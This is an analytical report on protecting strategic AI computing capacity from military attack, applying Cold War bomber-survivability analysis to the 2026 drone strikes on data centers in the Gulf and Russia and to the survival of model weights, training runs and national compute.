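# Hardening, dispersal, mobility and rebuilding as ways to protect strategic AI compute

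## What makes a weapon or a computing site survivable?

Survivability is the share of a capability that remains usable after an attack of a stated size and kind. The idea comes from nuclear planning. From the early 1950s, American analysts asked how much of a bomber or missile force would still work after an enemy attack, and whether burying it, spreading it out, keeping it moving or preparing to rebuild it would preserve more of it. The same question now applies to strategic compute, meaning AI computing capacity whose loss would change a state's military or economic position. Large data centers stand at known addresses, and protecting them became a practical problem when Iran struck data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. *Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger 2026) treats those strikes as a warning to military planners.

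### The force that is left

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is the attack that opens a war, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's forces rather than its cities. A second-strike force consists of weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Much of what strategists know about building such a force goes back to Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, which did research for the US Air Force.

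*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined where the US Air Force should base its bombers. The existing plan kept most of the force, including some 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and reconnaissance aircraft, at 30 bases in the United States, and would have flown the B-47s to overseas bases once war began. The team calculated that if 120 Soviet atomic bombs were used against the home bases without adequate warning, the United States would lose 75 to 85 percent of its medium bombers. With adequate warning, the loss fell below 20 percent because crews could fly the aircraft away. Bombers at the overseas bases would be even more vulnerable, so the team proposed operating from home and using foreign airfields only for brief refueling stops.

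*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) made the argument general by holding that a country deters attack with the force it would have left afterward. Many commentators believed that a few hydrogen bombs were enough to deter anyone. One of them, Richard Rovere, imagined ten thousand Soviet missiles facing ten obsolete American bombers and concluded that attacking would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombers would get through. Even if they were kept at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, the chance of one surviving the attack directed at it would be about one in a million. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a deterrent force: it must run affordably and safely in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses, and destroy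 the target. If neither side's force could survive a first blow, he wrote, each side would have a reasonable hope of living only if it fired first, like gunfighters in a Western.

Survivability therefore always depends on the attack. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that every defense planned for the bombers of the 1950s would fail against a ballistic missile arriving with essentially no warning. Leitenberg (2026) similarly argues that a country has no fixed counterforce capability, because it depends on who has already struck, how hardened and dispersed the targets are, the accuracy and yield of the weapons, and the tactics used.

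### The arithmetic

If n weapons arrive at a target, each with probability p of destroying it, and their results are independent, the target survives with probability (1 − p)^n. The expected surviving value of a whole force is the sum of each target's value multiplied by its probability of survival.

In a simple example, a state has 100 units of computing capacity and an attacker has ten weapons, each with an independent 50% chance of destroying the site it is aimed at. If all the capacity is at one site, the attacker aims all ten weapons there, and the site's chance of surviving is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, which leaves an expected 0.1 units. If the state splits the capacity equally among ten sites, far enough apart that no weapon can hit two, each site faces one weapon and the expected remainder is 50 units. If stronger construction cuts each weapon's chance of destroying a site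 to 10%, the expected remainder rises to about 35 units with one site and 90 units with ten.

| Layout, facing ten weapons | Units expected to survive, p = 0.5 | Units expected to survive, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One site of 100 units | 0.1 | 35 |
| Ten sites of 10 units | 50 | 90 |

The table slightly overstates the benefit of dispersal. An attacker facing the single soft site could stop after four weapons, which leave it a 6 percent chance of survival, and keep the other six. Reducing each of ten soft sites to the same chance takes forty weapons. The number of weapons needed grows only in proportion to the number of sites, so an attacker with forty can cancel the benefit of dispersal. Achieving the same result takes 27 weapons against one hardened site and 270 against ten.

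The formula is crude, but it comes close to the results of far more elaborate work. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) considered an attack by 250 Soviet missiles on a force at 55 bases. It assumed that somewhat under half of the missiles would work and that each one that arrived would have about a 40 percent chance of damaging the parked aircraft. With roughly two arrivals per base, the formula predicts that 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of the aircraft would survive. RAND's estimate was about 30 percent. The formula also makes Wohlstetter's one-in-a-million figure look less odd. Ten thousand missiles against ten bombers is a thousand shots at each, so a kill probability of only 1.4 percent per shot is enough to produce that figure.

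A plan that assumes sites will fail independently is vulnerable to correlated loss, in which one cause takes out several sites. In the 1954 study, the fate of all the home bases depended largely on whether warning came in time. With an even chance of warning, about half the bombers would survive on average, but in any actual attack either about four-fifths would survive or about four-fifths would be destroyed. The Gulf data centers had the same problem. According to Herzinger, their operators had planned for the loss of one zone (a separately housed group of facilities), but the strikes took out several at once.

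The exchange ratio is what the attacker must spend, in weapons or dollars, for each unit of capability destroyed. Wohlstetter compared a squadron of heavy bombers, costing perhaps $500 million over five years with its tankers and equipment, with an intercontinental missile costing perhaps $16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favor, which implies around three missiles per squadron. For someone deciding whether to build more protection, though, the useful comparison is between the price of one more shelter or site and the price of the extra weapons that would cancel it. This marginal comparison can favor the defender even when the overall ratio heavily favors the attacker.

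Another useful measure is the cost of each weapon or site that survives an attack. Wohlstetter and colleagues found that a package of defenses for overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but lowered the cost of each bomber still available after an attack by 35 percent, which implies that the share surviving had doubled.

### What each method forces the attacker to do

Hardening makes a fixed site more resistant to damage through burial, blast-resistant structures or protected spares. It lowers p, so the attacker must aim better, use a larger warhead or fire more often. RAND estimated that destroying 80 percent of the bomber force would take 250 missiles if the aircraft stood in the open and 16,800 if they sat in shelters built to withstand 200 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. (RAND gives both 70 and 80 percent for a 250-missile attack.) If the 16,800 missiles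 were spread over 55 bases, each would have about a half of one percent chance of destroying a given sheltered bomber. At Wohlstetter's price per missile, the additional missiles would have cost about $265 billion, compared with about $1.7 billion for the group of measures that consisted mostly of shelters.

That margin depended on RAND's assumption that half of the Soviet missiles would miss by more than five nautical miles. Manned bombers could place a ten-megaton bomb within a few thousand feet of a target, so the same shelters raised the number of aircraft needed by only about 40 percent. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber argues that accuracy has since improved so much that hardening no longer protects nuclear forces as well as it once did, and that better remote sensing has similarly weakened concealment.

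Active defense uses interceptors, guns and jammers to stop a weapon before it hits. The attacker has to send more weapons, or add decoys and jamming, to get the same number through. RAND simulated the Air Force spending an entire $3.4 billion budget on Talos, an anti-aircraft missile. Almost none of 500 bombers flying at medium altitude reached their targets. When the attackers used decoys and electronic countermeasures, enough got through to destroy a large part of the defended force, and Talos did nothing against ballistic missiles.

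Dispersal splits a capability over sites far enough apart that one weapon or raid cannot destroy several. For a nuclear weapon, Wohlstetter pointed out, that distance is the bomb's lethal diameter, and putting an ocean between two bases adds little protection. An attacker needs at least one more weapon for each new site, and a bigger raid is easier to detect. But roughly one more weapon is also enough to offset each new site. In RAND's analysis, spending its hypothetical $3.4 billion on spreading the bombers over 126 bases doubled the number that survived one particular Soviet raid, but left the United States no better off against a somewhat larger one. Even 330 bases, an option then under discussion, would not have been enough.

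Mobility means moving a capability often enough that an attacker cannot aim at a known place. The attacker must then track the target continuously, or search for it and strike before it moves again. Missile submarines do this well, although Wohlstetter noted that they had severe trouble with his third hurdle, because an enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the command centers. Keeping bombers in the air was expensive, and raising the share airborne at any moment from 4 percent to 9 would have cost another $3.4 billion.

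Location uncertainty protects a target when the attacker doesn't know which of many places holds it. The attacker must then hit empty sites as well as occupied ones, or get better intelligence. If one target might be at any of ten sites, an attacker with five weapons and p = 0.5 has a 25 percent chance of destroying it, against 97 percent if its location were known. The 1954 study proposed a modest version for the refueling bases, with irregular visits, feints and dummy B-47s to draw bombs onto empty airfields. The MX missile program later took the idea much further.

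Reconstitution restores a capability after its destruction, from spares, surviving sites or new production. An attacker who wants lasting results must strike again, or find and destroy the means of repair in the first raid. RAND proposed preparing roughly a thousand alternate airfields, and calculated that even a very heavy attack on runways would leave about half of the fully usable airfields open. Some of the preparation was very cheap. The 1954 team noticed that bases did not stock the parts most likely to suffer blast damage, such as control surfaces and bomb-bay doors, because those parts seldom wore out in peacetime. Without them, lightly damaged bombers could sit idle for weeks or months.

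No method did well alone. In a joint missile and bomber attack, a force that had spent $3.4 billion only on more bombers could destroy at most 8 percent of its assigned Soviet targets if no aircraft were on alert. Dividing the same sum among shelter, warning, faster response and recovery let it destroy 85 percent. *Evaluating Commercial Contributions to Space Domain Mission Assurance* (Dogget, 2019) describes a similar list of methods in the Pentagon's 2015 scheme for protecting satellites, which includes defensive operations, reconstitution and six kinds of resilience, including distribution, protection and deception.

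### The parts of AI compute

AI runs on chips, which in this report means specialized processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A cluster is a large group of chips, often many thousands, connected by a fast network so they can work on one problem. Clusters sit in data centers, which supply electricity and remove heat. A campus is one site with several data center buildings that share power and cooling. Those shared systems may be easier targets than the chips.

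A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, which engineers can store as files and copy like any other data. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce those weights. Operators periodically save a checkpoint during the run, a snapshot from which they can resume after a failure. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

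Software and data can leave a threatened site while the hardware stays behind, which gives compute a form of mobility that bombers never had. The moved work still needs chips at its destination. Herzinger reports that cloud companies moved work out of the target area after the Gulf strikes. He works for Microsoft and declares a commercial interest in distributed cloud computing, which he favors over the data centers that governments build to keep control of their data. He argues that a single data center remains a fixed target however well it is defended.

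The larger difference from the nuclear case is that compute is mainly a productive asset, whereas a missile force exists to retaliate and can do its job while sitting idle for decades. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI chips to become a "currency" of economic power, because a large collection of capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce and the number a country could run would depend on its chips. Military systems use compute too, but most of the value of such a workforce lies in ordinary daily output. Any protection that slows the machines, or keeps some idle as spares, therefore reduces output every day, even if no attack comes. Partial losses also count differently. A first strike on a missile force fails if the surviving tenth can still devastate the attacker, but an attacker who destroys nine-tenths of a country's compute may regard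 that as success.

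## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

Data centers came under attack in two wars in 2026. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. In September, Russia struck data centers in Ukraine, and in October, Ukraine began a drone campaign against data centers in Russia. Most of the sites provided ordinary cloud computing, but the Russian buildings housed three AI supercomputers.

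### The Gulf

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions, each made up of several availability zones. The UAE region has three, labeled mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. A customer with copies in two zones should be able to keep operating if either one fails.

On March 1, "objects" hit a data center in the mec1-az2 zone and started a fire. AWS said in a status notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, that the fire department had shut off power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire. AWS expected to need several hours to restore connectivity. Backup generators can keep a data center running when the grid fails, but not when firefighters need the power off. By the next day a second zone had lost power and the third had connectivity problems, according to The Stack's *Get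 your data out now, says AWS on ME-CENTRAL-1*, and AWS was telling customers to move important data out of the region.

Late on March 2, AWS attributed the disruption to drones, which had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain by landing nearby. The company listed structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* quoted AWS as saying that two of its three UAE zones, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3, remained "significantly impaired". AWS had earlier estimated that recovery would take several hours, but now expected it to be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

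Some of this damage came after the explosions, when firefighters cut the power and water reached the equipment. A drone is therefore more likely to disable a data center than the size of its warhead would suggest, which affects the choice of p in the survival formula.

In an early assessment, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive, affecting everything from banking to consumer services. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* also recorded a strike on March 11 against a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. The data center held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guard, and the strike disrupted their pay. On the same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, including facilities of Amazon,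 Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle.

On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover some customer data, which made the earlier description "moderate" look optimistic. Accounts differ on how much was lost. In its statement on the UAE, copied on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, AWS wrote that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in" mec1-az2. It was still working on the other two zones, including mec1-az1, which it had not listed as significantly impaired in March. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*, citing the AWS status page, adds that customers also permanently lost the data in all of the Bahrain zones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* instead refers to data held only at two of the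 damaged facilities. These versions may be compatible, since a zone can contain more than one building, but only the finding about mec1-az2 can be checked against AWS's wording. The Bahrain loss is also hard to reconcile with the March account of one near miss at one facility, which would not normally be enough to ruin every zone in a region.

The loss was not a catastrophe for most customers. AWS said that most had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. The region's computing capacity recovered much more slowly, and its cloud services were still disrupted in September.

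### Ukraine and Russia

Russian attacks in late September damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and infrastructure belonging to the telecommunications companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. A strike on September 23 disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Moscow claimed that the data centers supported Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine then struck back, which President Volodymyr Zelensky called retaliation in kind.

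Ukraine's main target was Yandex, an internet company that provides Russians with search, email, taxis, deliveries, payments and cloud computing. Drones hit three of its six data centers in four days.

| Date | Site | Immediate result | AI supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Fire and complete shutdown | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Several modules knocked out | None |
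| October 11 | Vladimir | Complete shutdown | Galushkin |

The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to Antoniuk. The Kaluga campus accounted for 63 megawatts of that. *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, from Tom's Hardware, gives its area as 1.4 million square feet. Kaluga was the only one of the three sites that did not shut down completely. Its division into modules may have limited the damage, though the raid may simply have been smaller or less accurate.

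Meduza, citing BBC News Russian, reports that Yandex regularly practiced for the loss of a data center by shutting down one of its six sites and moving the work to the other five. That is a sensible drill for fires, power cuts and broken cables. If each of the six sites were out of service 1 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, exactly three would be out together for only about ten minutes a year. But Ukraine could choose the targets and timing of its strikes, and it hit the second and third sites before Yandex could repair the first. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. AWS had suffered the same kind of correlated loss in March, when drones disabled two zones of a three-zone region.

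When Yandex lost half its data centers, retailers, banks and news sites went down along with the company's own services. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers by mid-2026. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports problems at Pulkovo airport and with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. It also reports that people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Two Russian federal information systems, for veterinary oversight and pesticide tracking, also went into emergency mode, which the country's agricultural watchdog attributed to a power outage in the Vladimir region.

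Yandex advised its customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. Customers who did so gained a second operator, but many were still exposed to the same campaign. By October 23, drones had also hit a server farm of VKontakte, the social network in the same group as VK Cloud, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

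### The supercomputers

For more than two weeks, nobody outside Yandex knew whether its AI machines had survived. The Council on Foreign Relations article of October 16 predicted a setback for Russian AI because the supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, American chips that Russia would struggle to replace. An Associated Press report on October 22, which Fortune carried, went further in its headline, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

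On October 26, Yandex announced that the drones had damaged none of its three supercomputers. It had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at new ones, where they would resume running its services and training language models. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) also cites a source close to the company, via Forbes Russia, who said that the machines do not depend on one another. The claim that they were undamaged rests on the word of Yandex, which has an interest in reassuring customers and investors.

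Even if the claim is true, the supercomputers were out of use for weeks. Sasovo shut down on October 8 and Vladimir on October 11, and Yandex was still setting the machines up elsewhere on October 26. Galushkin was presumably idle for at least 15 days and the other two for at least 18, though none of them was damaged. An attacker who wants to delay a training run may only need to shut down the data center. The case also shows that chips can survive the loss of their data center and be moved to another within weeks, which is much too slow to avoid the next raid but faster than buying new chips.

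### The state of recovery by December

Recovery times varied widely. Some consumer services, including search, maps and email, began to return within days, with limits. On October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reported that the key functions of every Yandex service were working again.

Restoring stored data took longer. On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in Yandex Cloud and could not recover the remaining 2.84 percent, which Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and the absence of backups on its platform, and said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

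Yandex Disk, the consumer file storage service, fared better. Its data was 99.55 percent accessible on November 19, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). By December 2, eight weeks after the first strike, that share had reached 99.99 percent, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). To recover that much, Yandex must have had copies at other sites or found most of its storage equipment intact in the buildings that had shut down.

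None of these percentages measures computing capacity, for which the only figures are forecasts, most of them from the first days. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports an estimate from one of Kommersant's industry sources that replacement equipment could take up to six months to deliver. Other market participants thought it nearly impossible to obtain a significant volume of servers before the end of the year. A longer forecast appears in *Эксперты* (2026), from the regional news outlet JustMedia, which cites industry experts who expected the data centers to be fully restored by 2028. A company can therefore restore its services and files while much of its hardware is still missing, which leaves it with less in reserve for the next attack.

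Yandex restored its main services in three weeks, even though it was short of chips and still within range of Ukrainian drones. Amazon's services in the Gulf were still disrupted after six months, though Amazon is far richer. One likely reason is that Amazon could send its customers to regions in other countries, so it had less need to rebuild quickly in a war zone. Yandex's own services depended heavily on the six sites in Russia.

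After the attacks on Yandex, drones hit another data center on October 14. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls it Russia's biggest, though Tom's Hardware had said the same of Kaluga. It was apparently the site that the Council on Foreign Relations article describes as still under construction and belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. No backup or failover plan covers such a loss, because the site was not yet doing the work it was built for. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that Russia's AI industry was already struggling to get enough chips and electricity.

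Ukraine later struck a Russian finance ministry data center that reportedly holds tax databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*. Russia's defense ministry claimed further strikes of its own. According to Yicai's *俄国防部称打击乌数据中心、无人机工厂及船只* (2026), the ministry said that on December 3 its drones had hit a data center in the Kyiv region that served Ukraine's armed forces, as well as two 330-kilovolt substations supplying Ukrainian arms companies.

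### How far the cases carry over

All of these sites were within range of an enemy's drones. None was in the American or Chinese interior, and none was a frontier training campus, a very large complex where companies train the most advanced AI models. A campus in Iowa or Inner Mongolia would be much harder to reach, and an attacker able to reach it would probably use heavier weapons than drones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the strikes on Yandex should have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia was already years behind the United States and China.

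The three Yandex sites together drew less power than the first 200 megawatts due to start up in 2026 at a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE. Cloud work is easier to recover than a large training run because an operator can restart one customer's website in another city without moving other customers' sites.

It is also unclear how well the buildings could have withstood an attack. Meduza concludes that Yandex did not anticipate drone attacks when it designed its data centers, citing the company's user agreement. Only after the strikes had begun did Yandex amend the agreement to class drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it accepts no liability. The timing is decent evidence of what the company's lawyers expected, but weaker evidence of what its engineers expected. Still, the strikes are probably more informative about unprotected data centers than about heavily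 defended ones.

The companies' damage reports are not enough to calculate an exchange ratio, which would require knowing how many drones each side launched and how many the defenders shot down. They do show that a few nights of drone attacks can disable more capacity than a large operator has in reserve, and that data with a copy elsewhere usually survives.

### What the owners did next

Yandex is dispersing its cloud capacity across new, independent sites in the Russian regions and has turned backups on by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Default backups address the cause of data loss that customers could have avoided. The new sites should help if Ukraine's supply of drones is limited, but less if Ukraine can target them as fast as Yandex opens them.

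*Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Russian firms have been looking for sites for backup data centers in Kazakhstan and Belarus. A border may protect a data center better than distance, because Ukraine would have to attack a third country to hit one in Kazakhstan.

The Insider reports that other Russian data center operators have begun buying anti-drone equipment, and that some are hardening their external engineering infrastructure. Operators expect to pass the cost on to customers. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said his ministry was working with the defense ministry to protect Yandex's facilities.

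The most ambitious response is in the UAE, where the Emirati AI company G42 and American partners are leading a 5-gigawatt project that began as a plan for a single campus of ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The exact site, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate, so the project lost any protection secrecy had given it before the cluster opened.

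In September Reuters reported, citing six unnamed sources, that the UAE was quietly revising the plan. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the single campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground and placing those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and is likely to add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The backup systems would address the weakness that the AWS strikes exposed, unless firefighters had to switch them off along with the main ones. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, notes that the country is also considering building parts of Dubai's new main airport underground.

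G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This may be consistent with the unnamed sources' account, since two of them expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site, with some added protection from air attack, and only the later phases to move. If they are right, one of the planned five gigawatts will be built at the location on Iran's map. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and schedules.

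## What has to survive: the weights, the training run or the national capacity?

Officials in the UAE are considering putting the data centers that hold the country's most sensitive data inside mountains. Keeping a second copy of the data in another city or country costs much less than a tunnel, but the chips that process the data have no such backup. The right protection therefore depends on what the owner is trying to keep. For AI, the three main candidates are the weights of a finished model, a training run in progress, and the national capacity. National capacity means all the compute a country has available for training, research experiments and serving users, including military ones.

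### Weights

Weights take up little space compared with the machinery that produces them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Meta model with two trillion weights. At two bytes each, they would fit on one large hard drive, taking up about four terabytes. The customer data that Yandex could not recover took up roughly as much space as 25,000 such models.

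A few copies in different cities are enough to protect weights from a strike. If an attack has a 30 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently, the chance of losing all n copies is 0.3^n, which is 30 percent with one copy and about 0.2 percent with five. But each added copy could also be stolen. If each has a 2 percent chance of theft, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 2 percent with one copy, 10 percent with five and 18 percent with ten. Going from five copies to ten therefore adds almost nothing to survival and nearly doubles the risk of theft. These numbers are illustrative, and the risk of theft would probably rise more slowly in practice because copies under the same security system share its weaknesses.

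A copy of the weights is harder to guard when it is in use. A backup can be kept encrypted and offline, but a model that serves users has to be in the memory of chips that answer outside requests. RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a site that runs models would need hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access to reach the top level. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions rule out much ordinary use. If a country disperses its inference over thirty sites to protect it from missiles, it has to guard a working copy of its best model against espionage at every site.

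Weights are also useless without chips to run them, and they lose value with age. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months for language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, an owner who lost every copy could train an equally good model eight months after the original with half the compute. The know-how for doing so is in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, so it is harder to keep secret than the weights, but most of it would survive a strike on the data centers.

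### A training run

A checkpoint holds the current weights, the internal state of the training algorithm, and a record of which data the model has already seen. When Salpekar and colleagues trained on about 100,000 chips at Meta, the system normally saved a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step. Companies save this often because hardware fails frequently. At that scale, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes. But "remote" storage could still be on the same campus, and an owner worried about missiles would have to send some checkpoints much farther away.

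A failure loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which *PHOENIX* (2026) calculates as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. In practice, the average loss is an hour or less. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured a mean loss of 0.98 hours over 23 interrupted runs on a 504-chip cluster, although some unexpected failures lost two or three hours. For Meta's Llama 3, trained on 16,000 chips, *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an average failure would repeat 4,096 chip-hours of work, or 15 minutes for the whole cluster.

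After an attack, losing the cluster usually matters more than losing the work done since the last checkpoint. Suppose an attack destroys the cluster on day 60 of a 90-day run, one hour after the last checkpoint. The run then needs another s + (r + c)/f, where r is the time that was left, c is the age of the checkpoint, f is the size of the replacement cluster as a fraction of the original, and s is the time needed to find the replacement and start it up. If a half-size replacement is available immediately, the run needs another 60 days and two hours instead of 30 days.

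| What the owner has after the strike | Days to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cluster at once, checkpoint one hour old | 30 | 1 hour |
| Half-size cluster at once, same checkpoint | 60 | 30 days |
| Half-size cluster after 18 days, same checkpoint | 78 | 48 days |
| Half-size cluster at once, no surviving checkpoint | 180 | 150 days |

The third row uses 18 days because two of Yandex's supercomputers were out of use for at least that long. The formula assumes that half the chips do half the work, which is only roughly true. A smaller cluster breaks down less often, but engineers may have to rearrange the model to fit it.

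If the checkpoints survive a strike and the replacement cluster is half the size of the original, the delay equals the time that was left in the run. A strike on day 10 of a 90-day run therefore delays it by 80 days, while one on day 80 delays it by only ten. If the checkpoints are lost, the owner has to start again, so a later strike does more damage. Keeping checkpoints in a distant city therefore removes one reason for an attacker to wait until a run is nearly finished.

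An attack might also destroy only part of a cluster. Meta's 100,000 chips were spread over several neighboring buildings, and Salpekar and colleagues divided them into groups, usually 10 to 20, that each held a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out for repair and the other groups keep training. This cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised productive time from 44 to 80 percent. The same method might keep a run going, more slowly, after a drone wrecked one building, if the others still had power, cooling and a network. However, Meta designed it for broken chips and servers, which are much smaller failures than the loss of a whole building.

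A company that loses its main training cluster would most likely replace it with compute from its other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares over roughly the following year were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. A company could in principle give up some of that work to finish the run. But a year's spending is a poor guide to the size of its second-best cluster, so it might still not have enough chips in one place.

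Training runs are also getting longer, which gives an attacker more time to find and hit them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020. It expects training times to level off at around nine months, because beyond that developers would gain more by waiting for better chips and methods than by training for longer.

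### National capacity

A country can't back up its chips the way it can back up its weights. The arithmetic for bomber forces applies most directly to national capacity, because each site that goes down removes its share of the total. A site's capacity is limited by whichever of its chips, power and cooling is scarcest, so a campus with all its chips intact but only a fifth of its cooling can run at about a fifth of capacity.

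These losses differ a good deal in cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power available to the computing equipment), including $26 billion for servers and networks. An attack on cooling or transformers can therefore leave about two-thirds of the investment undamaged but idle until the owner can get replacement parts.

After an attack, a government can reserve the surviving capacity for the users that matter most to it. If the armed forces need 5 percent of national capacity, a country that has lost 80 percent still has four times what they need, and can free it by cutting off consumers and researchers. This works only if the military work can move to the surviving sites. Work that has to run at specially secured sites has far fewer places to go, and an attacker who knows which sites those are can concentrate on them.

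Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that companies benefit from running inference near users, because distance delays responses, but that training can happen almost anywhere. The machines that run inference for a region at war are therefore more likely to be within range of the fighting. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard targeted the Bahrain data center because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

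An attacker might want to stop one project, slow a rival's research in general, or disable AI services during a war, and each aim calls for a different attack.

| Attacker's aim | What the attacker must destroy | What helps the defender most |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one project | The cluster in use and any other large enough to take over | Distant checkpoints and a claim on another cluster |
| Slow a rival's research | A large share of national capacity, for months or years | Many sites and fast rebuilding |
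| Disable AI services in wartime | Chips, power or cooling at the sites that can serve the users in question | Spare capacity elsewhere, with the weights already there |

The first aim looks the easiest, since it may take only one successful raid, but the chance to achieve it passes quickly. Once a run is finished and the owner has copied the weights, a strike can only reduce the number of chips available to run the model. Stopping one run also does little for the second aim. If the final run takes 10 or 20 percent of a company's research compute, most of its research can continue elsewhere while it looks for a replacement.

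### How concentrated compute is

In early December 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The table shows the five largest by power. Computing capacity is in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance.

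| Site | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
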